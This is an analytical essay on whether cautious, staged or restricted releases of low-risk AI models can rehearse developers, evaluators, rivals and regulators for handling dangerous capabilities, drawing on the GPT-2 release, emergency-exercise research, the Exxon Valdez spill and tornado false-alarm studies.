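# Can low-stakes AI releases rehearse institutions for dangerous capabilities?

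## What it means to rehearse with a real release

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes delay a new model or release it in stages, even when they doubt that it is very dangerous. Part of the reason can be to practice for more dangerous models. The company, and the people outside it who would have to deal with such models, can learn how to test before release, whom to warn and how long to wait. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave this reason in November 2019, when it published the largest version of GPT-2, a language model that predicts the next word of a text. Others had released larger language models since August, so further delay did little to limit access to such systems. OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its timetable anyway to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process", which it hoped would be useful to developers of future powerful models.

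In early 2025, OpenAI's statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, described the caution over GPT-2 as an instance of "practicing for the AGI moment". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do all cognitive work at least as well as a person. OpenAI was by then moving away from that idea, as it had come to expect gradual progress and preferred to learn from each system in public use. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release and had since left the company, rejected the account. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage said none of the caution rested on expecting a sudden leap to AGI, and that OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step.

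OpenAI's statements at the time suggest that it meant the delay both as a precaution against misuse of GPT-2 and as preparation for later models. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the February announcement, gives fear of misuse as the reason for withholding the model. It also calls the decision an experiment and a case study for a debate about publication that the field would eventually need to have. Whether the delay was useful preparation is a separate question from whether GPT-2 warranted the precaution.

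### Ways of holding a model back

Staged release means making a model available in steps and watching what happens between them. Each step can add a larger version, another group of users or another function. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released GPT-2 by size, in four versions over nine months, from 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to about 1.5 billion. OpenAI left time between versions to study the smaller ones before deciding on the larger ones. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) adds that research on social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years, longer than most product schedules allow.

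Developers can also stage a release by user. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a few selected businesses on a service that the developer hosts, because the developer can then update or shut down every copy if something goes wrong. It puts publishing the model's weights (its parameters) last, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

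In a restricted release, only selected users get the model, and there is no fixed date for wider access. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes an overlapping idea, gated access, for users such as auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its faults. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises an older one, structured access, in which the developer offers a model only through an interface where it can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke permission. OpenAI foresaw in 2025 that it might have to limit some future models to trusted users, or release tools that an AI had made and withhold the AI itself. A staged release gives a company practice in deciding when to move to the next stage, whereas a restricted release gives it practice in continuing to refuse customers who want the model.

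A release drill is a staged or restricted release, or a planned delay, that a developer carries out at least partly to practise for a more dangerous model. Practice need only be part of the purpose, because a company will seldom hold a product back for practice alone. A recent delay at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a borderline case. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the first large phase of training, by at least six weeks. No incident had prompted the delay. The aim was to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its makers intend. These facts suggest precaution, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also presents Anthropic's measures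 as first steps towards voluntarily following a framework that he wants legislators to adopt. To that extent, the company was trying out a rule before anyone imposed it.

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm, such as giving serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI worried that GPT-2 could be used for fake news, impersonation and spam. A release drill assumes that the habits institutions form while handling risks like these will carry over to dangerous capabilities.

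Some of those habits are release norms, expectations that developers share about when and how to release a model. In 2019, machine learning researchers already expected one another to publish openly. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, therefore describes OpenAI as a "norm entrepreneur", an actor trying to replace an old expectation with a new one. She also warns that every norm gets only limited compliance, which is a serious weakness when one careless release could undo everyone else's restraint.

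### How emergency planners practise

Hospitals, fire services and health ministries have long rehearsed for rare disasters, and they have a settled vocabulary for it. The World Health Organization's exercise manual (WHO 2017) defines an exercise as a way to practise, train, monitor or evaluate capabilities by describing or simulating an emergency and responding to it. In a tabletop exercise, participants spend three to eight hours talking through what they would do while a facilitator gives them new developments, called injects. All other exercises are operations-based, meaning that people carry out their tasks, usually in real time. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), gives starting communications and mobilising staff as examples of these tasks.

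Operations-based exercises come in three main sizes. A drill repeats one function, with the real equipment, until people do it well. A command-post exercise, which WHO calls a functional exercise, puts the people who would coordinate a response under time pressure and tests whether their organisations work together. A full-scale exercise moves staff, vehicles and supplies into the field and comes as close to the real event as the organisers can manage. Larger exercises cost much more, so they are held less often. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) reports that England's health service requires its hospitals to hold a communication exercise every six months and a tabletop exercise once a year, but a command-post exercise and a major live exercise only every three years.

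An AI release fits this scheme awkwardly. It is operations-based and closest to a drill, because the staff do their real jobs with a real product. But there is no scripted emergency and nobody delivers injects, so if the model turns out to be harmless, the people watching for misuse never have to react to any. The make-believe is that the developer treats the model as more dangerous than it looks, which OpenAI in 2025 called "outsized caution relative to their apparent power".

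A second mismatch is that OpenAI, in February 2019, was still working out what its plan should be and said it was not sure of its decision. According to WHO, every type of exercise except the tabletop needs an existing response plan, which the exercise tests or makes habitual. OpenAI's release was therefore closer to a pilot study than to a drill, and a pilot study can succeed without making anyone better practised at responding.

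Planners treat an exercise as one stage in a cycle of planning, exercising, reporting and correcting. Participants hold a debriefing, called a "hot wash", immediately after the event. The organisers then write an after-action report on what the exercise showed and what should change. An action plan follows, which WHO says should set deadlines and name the officers responsible. FEMA's *HSEEP Information Sheet* (2020), a summary of changes to the American exercise programme, likewise calls for corrective actions that are specific, measurable and time-bound. WHO also advises running exercises as a series, each harder than the last, rather than as one-off events. This is perhaps the best precedent for starting with weak models.

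Skryabina and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on organisational learning between single-loop learning, in which an organisation repairs the procedure that failed, and double-loop learning, in which it also questions the assumptions and policies behind that procedure. For example, a developer that improves its contract with outside testers is engaged in single-loop learning. Asking whether the developer should choose the testers at all would require double-loop learning.

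The GPT-2 release produced something like an after-action report. Solaiman and colleagues end it with three recommendations: frameworks for weighing harms against benefits, shared arrangements for risk analysis, and channels of communication between organisations. They address these to AI practitioners in general, without making anyone responsible for them or setting a deadline, so by WHO's definitions the document is an exercise report without an action plan.

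A theatrical exercise displays readiness without testing or changing it. Display can be useful, and WHO lists public recognition and trust among the possible benefits of an exercise, but it becomes a problem when the organisation gains nothing else. Critics suspected that the GPT-2 release was just a publicity stunt, and Crootof concedes that a developer may overstate a danger to justify secrecy that serves its own interests. She proposes that developers disclose what the model can do and why they are withholding it, so that outsiders can judge whether the reasons are credible.

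### Who would be practising

The committee or executives who decide on a developer's releases would practise weighing harms against benefits before much evidence is available. Solaiman and colleagues found this hard even for GPT-2. Crootof doubts that the research team is always the right judge, and suggests that different kinds of harm may need to be judged by different bodies, some outside the company.

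Outside evaluators would practise getting access early enough for their findings to matter. OpenAI worked with four research organisations on GPT-2, but only after extensive negotiation over terms, and it published a template agreement for later developers to build on. Evaluators also need to be free to report bad results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that auditors may fear losing early access if they share unflattering results, and proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets it. By November 2026 Anthropic was working with embedded evaluators. Amodei had proposed giving these outsiders access similar to that of employees.

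Rivals would rehearse telling one another about upcoming releases and matching one another's restraint. They had little basis for doing so in 2019. OpenAI did not know whether or how soon other laboratories would publish something similar, and was largely unable to find out how far attempts to copy GPT-2 had progressed. Amodei trusts a less formal mechanism, the "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice, attracts recruits and customers by doing so, and thereby pushes its competitors to follow.

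Maintainers of widely used software would practise handling a flood of reported flaws and releasing fixes before attackers get a model as good as the one that found them. Only a model with some real skill at hacking can give them this practice. Regulators would practise reading a developer's test results and deciding whether to step in. OpenAI's 2019 announcement urged governments to track the capabilities and spread of AI systems, and Amodei now proposes laws on risk assessment, auditing and the pace of development.

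Emergency agencies have the least to gain from a low-stakes release, because they respond to harm and a model that hurts nobody gives them nothing to do. At most, they could practise receiving warnings. Solaiman and colleagues expected that signs of misuse would oblige OpenAI to alert the people affected, but left open how such warnings should work. A simulated emergency is the obvious alternative for these agencies.

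### The claim in four links

"Practice on weak models will help with dangerous ones" is too loose to test as it stands. It breaks into four narrower claims, each of which depends on the one before:

1. The release exercises a real routine. Somebody has to decide, test, warn or wait, in roughly the way a dangerous model would require.
2. The routine or norm survives until it is needed, through changes of staff, strategy and competition.
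3. People use it when the stakes are high and holding back is expensive.
4. The outcome is better than it would have been without the practice.

The second and third links together make up what educators call transfer, the use in a real emergency of something people learned or built in practice. If each of the four links had a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about 24% of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). I invented these odds to illustrate why good evidence for one link settles little about the whole chain. Staged release would still be useful if the chain broke, because the intervals between stages can expose faults in the model being released.

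Evidence on the third link could come soon. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that staff at both companies consider some unreleased models too dangerous to release.

One way to grade such evidence is the Kirkpatrick model, a scale from the study of training that Skryabina and colleagues adopt from health education. It sorts the effects of a course or an exercise into four levels. Reaction is whether participants were satisfied, learning is what knowledge or skill they gained, behaviour is what they then did differently, and results are what changed in the output of the whole system, such as patients treated or attacks averted.

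Much of the early praise for the GPT-2 release belongs on the lowest level, because it shows only how people reacted. MIT Technology Review quoted Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body to which OpenAI belonged, calling the release "a useful experiment". *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, records that people in AI policy welcomed the effort even though the model was "not especially risky", and that the field agreed on no firm norms that year. The template agreement is better evidence, since it captured something OpenAI had learned and others could reuse. Evidence of changed behaviour would be a developer handling a later and more dangerous model differently because of what it had practised.

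The results of a rehearsal are the hardest thing to establish. Skryabina and colleagues note that mass-casualty incidents are so rare and unpredictable that studies of exercises have relied mainly on participants' own views of what helped. AI releases are also hard to judge because an uneventful release can mean either that a dangerous model was handled well or that the model was harmless.

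## Why practice might carry over to a real danger, and why it might not

The case for release drills rests heavily on reasoning about how practice works, because outcomes are so hard to interpret. An oil spill makes that reasoning more concrete. On 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off southern Alaska and lost nearly 11 million gallons of oil. The companies and agencies responsible had at least five contingency plans between them. The sociologist Lee Clarke spent ten days in Alaska interviewing the people involved, then tried to explain in *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (1989) why these plans had helped so little.

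### What practice could build

The most direct benefit of practice is that people learn their roles. On the night of the spill, a state official woke the president of Alyeska, the company that runs the Alaska pipeline for its oil-company owners, and asked for aircraft to spread dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil. The president allegedly did not believe the alarm and went back to sleep. Others would not make important decisions on their own. One official compared them to an airline pilot who loses an engine and radios the chief executive to ask what to do. At an AI developer, a safety manager might similarly see an alarming test result two days before a launch and not know whether she may stop it. Releasing even a harmless model can settle that question if somebody has to use the authority to stop a launch.

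Practice also brings organisations together before they need each other. OpenAI had to negotiate agreements with outside researchers at length over GPT-2, and a company that already has such agreements can start testing its next model sooner. But these relationships help only if the organisations are free to act. Clarke doubts that better coordination would have saved the Alaskan coast. The plans already contained elaborate arrangements for more than a dozen organisations, and he thinks the trouble was closer to too much organisation than too little. For days, none of the major organisations protected the salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay with boom, a floating barrier that holds back oil. Local fishers pooled their money, bought boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and saved the bay.

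People discover gaps in a plan when they try to use its equipment and procedures. Alyeska's only barge for carrying boom was empty on the night of the spill, and reloading it took ten hours. The responders had 4,000 gallons of dispersant and needed nearly 500,000. A surprise exercise could have exposed both problems before the spill. *Staged release* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) describes a similar purpose for releasing AI models in steps. A developer can begin with a few users, or leave out functions such as fine-tuning (further training by the customer), and use that period to find and fix faults. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) applies the same thinking to safety procedures. He wants companies to start using them early and then improve them, as they do with products.

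Restricting one model can make it easier to restrict the next. A chief executive who wants to hold a model back can point to the earlier case, reuse its customer agreements and expect to surprise fewer investors. *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, a 2026 forum post, applies this idea to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. It recommends turning the programme into a regular release process whose track record could guide later policy.

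Precedents can also work against caution. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) points out in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that if everyone gets used to releasing models the moment they are ready, the habit affects other companies' decisions too. If a developer lifts every restriction after a few weeks, customers will also come to expect that, and they may demand it even when a model needs to stay restricted for a year.

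A company also loses less by holding back if its rivals do the same, so each company wants evidence of what the others will do. Low-stakes releases let them gather it without giving up much. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, another forum post, proposes that laboratories lengthen the gaps between major releases in small steps. No participant would lose much ground at any step, and all of them could shorten the gaps again if a laboratory outside the agreement didn't slow down. Companies that had kept such promises several times would have some reason to trust one another. But a company that delays a harmless model by two weeks has shown only that it will give up two weeks' revenue, so its rivals still don't know what it would do with a dangerous model worth billions.

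### How practice can fail or do harm

These benefits can all fade, because staff leave and people forget skills they seldom use. It may be worse if people remember what they practised but it doesn't suit the emergency at hand. *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, which the University of Chicago Press published during the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill, explains how the oil industry came to promise so much in Alaska. Industry planners took assumptions from small spills in fairly enclosed water, where a clean-up can succeed, and applied them with little change to a very large spill. According to Clarke, nobody had ever recovered even 20% of the oil from a spill on open water.

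According to Mauro Guillén's 2001 review of Clarke's book on disaster planning, electricity companies used plans that worked for natural disasters as blueprints for nuclear accidents, which are rarer and much harder to deal with. AI developers could easily make the same mistake. A company that has learned to handle a spam-writing model by watching for misuse and then widening access may repeat the routine with a model that can help someone make a pathogen. With that model, a single misuse while the company is still watching could be catastrophic.

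Success can make an organisation careless. The Alaska pipeline operated for 12 years without a catastrophic spill, and during that time its operator, Alyeska, gave the members of its dedicated spill team other main duties. When a Coast Guard vice-admiral heard that the Exxon Valdez had run aground, he thought it impossible, because "we have the perfect system". Clarke uses the term "disqualification heuristic" for the habit of filtering out signs of danger and dwelling on the years without an accident. A run of uneventful releases could make an AI company careless in the same way, especially if most of the models were harmless anyway. Its staff would then have a long record of safe releases but almost no evidence about whether their safeguards work.

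Clarke's best-known idea is that some plans, which he calls "fantasy documents", serve mainly as symbols. The phrase came to him after he searched the public library in Valdez, a small town near the spill, and found that the town had a plan for nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. Alyeska did have a plan for a large spill, because state regulators had insisted on one. In two pages, the company assumed light winds, low seas, flawless communication and perfect coordination between agencies. It predicted that crews would recover half the oil at sea and that about 5% would remain in the environment. When the spill happened, Alyeska's full emergency crew took at least 14 hours to arrive, and by the third day winds of 70 miles an hour were keeping ships and aircraft away.

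Clarke argues in *Mission Improbable* (1999) that organisations use fantasy documents to convince audiences that experts have a danger under control. This doesn't require a conspiracy. Guillén stresses that the plans grow out of conflicts among companies, regulators, courts, protest groups and the press, and in Alaska the state's own environmental officials approved Alyeska's plan. Reports written after a disaster can serve the same purpose. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009) that the people who write them often want mainly to prove that somebody in authority has "done something". A developer's published account of a staged release could also be a fantasy document.

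It is less clear whether these documents do harm or are merely useless. Guillén finds that Clarke sometimes treats them as unconnected to an organisation's daily work and sometimes argues that they reduce vigilance and displace learning. Guillén suspects that they do harm but wants better evidence. Clarke's book also includes several disasters that realistic plans made less severe. In his 1989 report, Clarke contrasted the oil industry with nuclear operators and airline pilots, who train in simulators. One test of a release drill is therefore whether the organisers let anything go wrong.

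### Repairing a procedure or questioning it

An organisation can practise often and still prepare for the wrong thing if it only repairs its procedures and never questions the policy behind them. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön called this single-loop learning, and called learning that also questions the policy double-loop. Argyris (1982) thought that the overwhelming majority of learning in organisations was single-loop, because managers design audits and quality controls to get the job done within existing policy. For example, after a banned customer gets in through a reseller, a developer may tighten its checks without asking whether vetting customers protects against the danger it fears most, which might be theft of the model's weights.

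Argyris's work also offers perhaps the best theoretical reason to practise while little is at stake. *Chris Argyris*, an overview of his ideas on the education website infed, quotes the researchers Edmondson and Moingeon on why double-loop learning becomes "all but impossible" when much is at stake, which is when organisations need it most. People who feel threatened hide embarrassing facts and avoid testing their assumptions in public. A release that threatens nobody's job may be the best chance to ask awkward questions, although managers then have the least reason to ask them. Argyris and his associates did most of the research on the theory, so it has had little independent testing.

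### How a release differs from a drill

A fire brigade can stop a drill at any moment, and nobody loses a sale while it lasts, whereas an AI release involves a real and profitable product. Staff who turn away a paying customer therefore get practice that no tabletop exercise can reproduce, but the company running the exercise also gains by ending it early. Clarke saw this kind of financial pressure behind the 2010 oil spill, when the drilling rig cost nearly a million dollars a day and was overdue at another site.

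In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) doubts that AI companies will behave better as the money involved grows. He compares OpenAI to an oil company that promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. His objection applies to release drills because a company can practise restraint for years and still decide that it is not yet time to use it.

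Nobody can recall published weights, so some mistakes in a release are permanent. Mowshowitz therefore thinks a developer can responsibly move faster if it keeps the model on its own servers. OpenAI did not have that freedom with GPT-2 because it published weights at each stage, so it could cancel the next stage but not undo earlier ones.

A developer's rivals never agreed to take part in the rehearsal, so while it holds a model back, they can copy it, launch something similar or win over the waiting customers. Leads in AI have also been short. Alexander notes that small start-ups released their own image generators within a few months of OpenAI's DALL-E. Competitors may conclude from a delay that another developer's restraint is a business opportunity, which is the opposite of what a release drill should lead them to expect.

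The later danger may also be something other than misuse. Staged release can help against misuse because the developer decides who gets the model and when, and Stein-Perlman limits his discussion to misuse by people outside the laboratory. Delaying release doesn't prevent a model from causing harm inside the company while staff are still testing it.

Safety methods that work on weak models can also fail on stronger ones. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025) gives one author's view and was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could cause human extinction. It cites OpenAI's 2023 concession that the company's alignment techniques depended on human supervision and would not scale to systems much smarter than people. Staff could practice such techniques on weak models until they worked every time and still not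 learn where they fail.

### The argument over gradual progress

How much these differences matter depends partly on how AI develops. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI said that if AGI arrives in a sudden jump, the only option is to practice with exaggerated caution. It now expects gradual progress, and it concluded that in this case deployment helps safety, because developers learn from each system about the next. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2023 in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, which presented releasing weaker systems as a way to avoid having only "one shot to get it right".

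Developers have the strongest reason to hold release drills if AI capabilities jump suddenly, because they would have no better way to prepare. But a sudden jump also makes the practice least likely to carry over, because the dangerous system would differ most from the ones they had practised on. If progress is gradual, practice is more likely to carry over, but ordinary releases already provide much of the learning. Drills would add most if models improved gradually but institutions still needed to rehearse something that an ordinary launch never requires, such as refusing to release a finished product.

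The MIRI response objects to OpenAI's use of the word "continuous". Forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the trend they would have predicted from past data, and such progress can be very fast. OpenAI expects AI to start transforming the world within a few years, and eventually to change it more than it has changed since the 1500s. Being able to predict changes that large would not make them manageable. The response also criticises OpenAI's hope that more capable systems will help to align still stronger ones. Nobody knows how large the gap is between the capability needed for that work and the capability needed to cause a catastrophe, so the response places the burden of proof on OpenAI.

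Mowshowitz accepts gradual deployment for now, with proper precautions. He worries about what he calls phase changes, points at which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. Even steady progress can reach such a point suddenly. He therefore thinks gradual deployment is good only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". He defends the caution over GPT-2, which many people later ridiculed, because OpenAI could not have known that nothing would happen and was testing this while it could still turn the model off. That last point is too generous, since OpenAI could turn off only the versions it had not yet published.

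Learning from each release also takes time. Alexander writes that a company committed to gradual adaptation would release one system, wait until society had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release another. OpenAI instead launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot the following February, and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months.

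Alexander also describes an argument for saving delays until later. Studying industrial robot arms in the 1970s would have taught researchers nothing useful about controlling advanced AI, and time spent studying today's models may likewise teach them less than the same time spent on stronger ones. On that view, a developer with a lead over its rivals should save it and slow down just before the dangerous models arrive. Alexander is sceptical, partly because the alignment researchers he had spoken to already had more than enough to study, and partly because the plan requires companies to give up their lead when it is most valuable. A release drill is arguably a compromise, because the developer gives up a little of its lead now to make it more believable that it would give up much more later.

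Stein-Perlman raises a different doubt, that the steps between models may be too small for staging to matter. In April 2024, he thought few releases substantially advanced the state of the art. Staging also seemed superfluous to him if a company already tested thoroughly, kept a margin of safety and monitored use, although he did not believe any company did all of this very well. He expected staging to become more important once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. Hacking may now be closer to that point, since *The Glasswing Standard* reports a measurable jump in cybersecurity capabilities with Mythos. But his doubts are about staging as a safeguard, so they don't settle whether it is useful as practice.

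### What unannounced practice costs

People may stop taking a developer's restrictions seriously if it restricts harmless models. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of new models are dangerous, and that a developer restricts 95% of those and, by mistake, 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would restrict 95 dangerous and 45 harmless ones, so a restricted model would have a 68% chance of being dangerous (95 ÷ 140). If the developer also restricted harmless models for practice without saying so, and ended up restricting 40% of them, it would restrict 360 harmless models, and the chance would fall to 21% (95 ÷ 455).

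| Out of 1,000 new models | Dangerous, restricted | Harmless, restricted | Chance that a restriction means danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drills | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| Unannounced drills | 95 | 360 | 21% |
| Labelled drills, left out of the count | 95 | 45 | 68% |

The developer is just as good at spotting danger in all three cases. Labelling the 315 drills avoids the loss, because outsiders can set them aside and read every other restriction as before. But people who know they are in a drill may behave differently, so a labelled drill is a weaker test of them. The developer must also be confident that the model is harmless before labelling a restriction a drill, and OpenAI did not have that confidence in February 2019. If the developer ever labels a real danger as a drill to avoid alarming customers, outsiders can no longer trust its labels.

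The calculation shows how much a careful observer should learn from a restriction, but real people may react differently. American tornado warnings offer a way to check, because about three in four are false alarms, close to the 79% in the example with unannounced drills. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado followed. It used statistical regression to separate the ratio's effect from that of other factors, such as a tornado's intensity. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between areas), it estimated 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The study had no data on how people responded to the warnings, so the explanation that people ignored them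 is an inference.

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) looked at behaviour directly, using interviews with residents within a month of a tornado warning. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. The researchers urged caution about this result, partly because most earlier work on hurricanes, floods and other hazards had found no such effect. Respondents also seemed hardly to notice false alarms. Almost 65% rated their local frequency 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas.

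Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found little sign that false alarms do harm. They surveyed about 4,000 adults in the southeastern United States and matched the answers to each county's warning record over five years. Neither the false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. But the survey relied on memory, and the average false-alarm ratio in respondents' counties was about 87%, which left few places with reliable warnings for comparison. Simmons and Sutter's casualty figures do not rely on memory and cover the whole country, so the risk to credibility is worth taking seriously, though its size is uncertain.

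AI restrictions also have a different audience from tornado warnings. Millions of householders receive tornado warnings without ever seeing the statistics, whereas the few regulators, software maintainers and journalists who follow AI releases can track a developer's record and might punish a bad one more severely. They can also judge whether a false alarm was reasonable. Even householders do this to some extent: in Trainor and colleagues' interviews, most of those who understood the term "false alarm" commented, without prompting, on whether the warning had been justified. A developer that publishes its reasons may keep its credibility after a mistake. However, labelling an exercise as practice may not work perfectly. Some respondents counted siren tests as false alarms, and they were slightly more likely to do nothing after a real warning, although this link disappeared when the researchers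 allowed for other factors.

A developer could instead protect its credibility by restricting fewer models. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, American forecasters did something similar when they raised the threshold for issuing a tornado warning, which reduced false alarms but meant that they missed more storms. Simmons told the newspaper that he saw merit in reducing false alarms. But his earlier study with Sutter had suggested that forecasters could not reduce casualties by accepting more missed storms in return for fewer false alarms, or the reverse. The trade looks worse with AI, because a developer that wrongly publishes the weights of a dangerous model cannot take them back. Labelling drills as drills is a less harmful way to protect credibility.

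## What reviews, trials and statistical comparisons of exercises found

Hospitals and ambulance services have held exercises for decades, so they are the obvious place to check whether practice helps in a real emergency. In most published studies, participants knew more and felt better prepared after an exercise, but very few researchers have studied how participants then performed in a real emergency.

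### What the reviews found

Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues (2017), in *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?*, searched four medical databases and analysed 86 studies, about three-quarters of them American. After the exercises, participants knew more about emergency procedures, felt more confident and better understood their own and their partners' roles. Organisations mostly reported finding gaps in their plans. Only a few studies looked at later work or at a real response, and the team could not tell whether the gains lasted or had any benefit.

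In *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters*, Pek, Quah and colleagues (2023) screened 5,488 articles and kept 20 studies of full-scale exercises. All 20 were observational, meaning that researchers recorded what happened without deciding who would take part. The reviewers graded the evidence on the Kirkpatrick scale, which runs from reaction through learning and behaviour to results. Fifteen studies measured learning and seven measured participants' reactions. Only one reached behaviour and results, describing how responders performed and how many patients died after a Colorado school shooting that took place six months after a full-scale exercise.

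Much of this evidence measures performance rather than learning. Evaluators usually checked whether staff followed the protocols during the exercise, or how quickly and accurately they worked, and only two of the exercises included a before-and-after comparison. If a team sorted 80% of its casualties correctly, we know how well it performed but not how much it learned from the exercise. Similarly, a smooth staged release doesn't show that an AI developer's staff learned from it, because they may have been just as capable beforehand.

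Exercises seem to be good at exposing faults. *Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events* (Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach, 2022) reviewed 22 papers, selected from 6,883 titles, about simulations that tested a medical response where staff would really work. One lesson was that people should carry out every step. Staff who only pretend to fetch a key, or to turn on the water in a decontamination tent, may discover in a real emergency that they don't know where the key is or how the water works. This is a reason to practise with real AI releases, in which someone has to sign the contract with the outside tester and answer the angry customer.

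Thirteen of the 22 papers (59%) reported changes that the organisation had made or planned in response to the faults, such as colour-coded clothing to show who had which role. Some hospitals in the other nine papers may have made changes without publishing them, but some of the 13 reported only planned changes. Ledbury and colleagues concluded that the literature tends to treat the exercise itself as the goal.

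They also noticed that the problems found in exercises, such as poor communication and unclear roles, keep turning up in reports on real incidents. They take this as support for the view that exercises strengthen a real response. The overlap is good evidence that exercises expose the right problems, but it would also appear if organisations kept finding these problems and never fixed them.

Waring, Moisi and colleagues (2024) are somewhat more positive in *Identifying what components of full-scale emergency exercises improve disaster response learning*. They reviewed 31 studies published since 2000 and found signs of better critical thinking, better communication and lower stress, which they attribute to features such as realism and debriefing. These gains are still mainly at Kirkpatrick's second level, learning.

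Cheaper simulations might work nearly as well as live exercises. In the Emergo Train System, staff respond in real time to a simulated disaster by moving paper casualties and magnetic symbols around whiteboards. Until 2016, British hospitals could use it to meet their duty to hold live exercises. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, compared it with live exercises across 36 studies and concluded that the two produce similar learning. If that is right, an AI developer could get much of the benefit of a release drill from a simulation, without losing sales.

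The comparison is weak, though. Only six of the 36 studies covered Emergo-type exercises, and none of those six reported on teamwork or command and control, which are important when several organisations respond together. Ratwatte and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies, and they cite only one study for their claim that Emergo training carries over to real emergencies. Other evidence that training carries over also comes from single events, such as the Manchester Arena bombing, after which hospital staff told Skryabina and colleagues that recent practice had helped them.

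### Hospitals that exercise often

In *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance*, Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger (2013) tried to measure performance more objectively. They used their own evaluation tool to score hospitals in a statewide US tabletop exercise about a hazardous materials emergency. Hospitals that had taken part in at least three exercises in the previous three years scored significantly higher than the rest. Scores did not differ significantly by hospital size, teaching status, preparedness training or participants' years of experience in the field.

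One would expect that pattern if exercises work and classroom training does little. It also makes some rival explanations less likely, for example that big teaching hospitals both exercise more and perform better. But the test was an exercise, so the hospitals with the most practice at exercises had an advantage that might not help them in a real chemical spill.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody assigned hospitals to hold exercises often or rarely. A hospital with a determined emergency manager and supportive executives will probably hold more exercises and also do better at everything else. Suppose that well-managed hospitals score 80 points, others score 60, and exercises have no effect. The two kinds are equally common, but three-quarters of the well-managed hospitals exercise often and only a quarter of the others do. The frequent exercisers would then average 75 points and the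 rest 65, a ten-point gap due entirely to management.

Some evidence links frequent exercises to better support. Dausey and Moore (2014), in *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, ran 12 tabletop exercises on pandemic influenza in Asia, the Middle East and Africa between 2006 and 2008. In 2013 they interviewed health officials from some of the countries about what had happened since. Countries that already had an exercise programme were much more likely to hold exercises regularly afterwards. The main obstacles for the others were lack of money and limited support from leaders. One country with no previous experience later organised many exercises of its own, which its officials credited partly to having taken part, so exercises can also build support as well as depend on it.

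Any comparison between AI companies will have the same problem. A developer that stages its releases may have cautious executives who would have handled a dangerous model carefully even without rehearsal.

### Trials, and how long the gains last

Random assignment solves this problem because, on average, it makes the groups alike in everything except the training. In *Preparing medical first responders for crises*, Baetzner, Wespi and colleagues (2022) found 55 studies of disaster training with at least some basis for comparison. Fourteen were randomised trials, and 35 tested a single group before and after training. Most of the 55 relied on knowledge tests or participants' self-reports.

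Several of the trials compared one kind of training with another, so they cannot show how much better either is than no training. In one, 56 medical students practised triage, the sorting of casualties by urgency, either on a screen or in a live scenario. Both groups improved, and neither did significantly better than the other.

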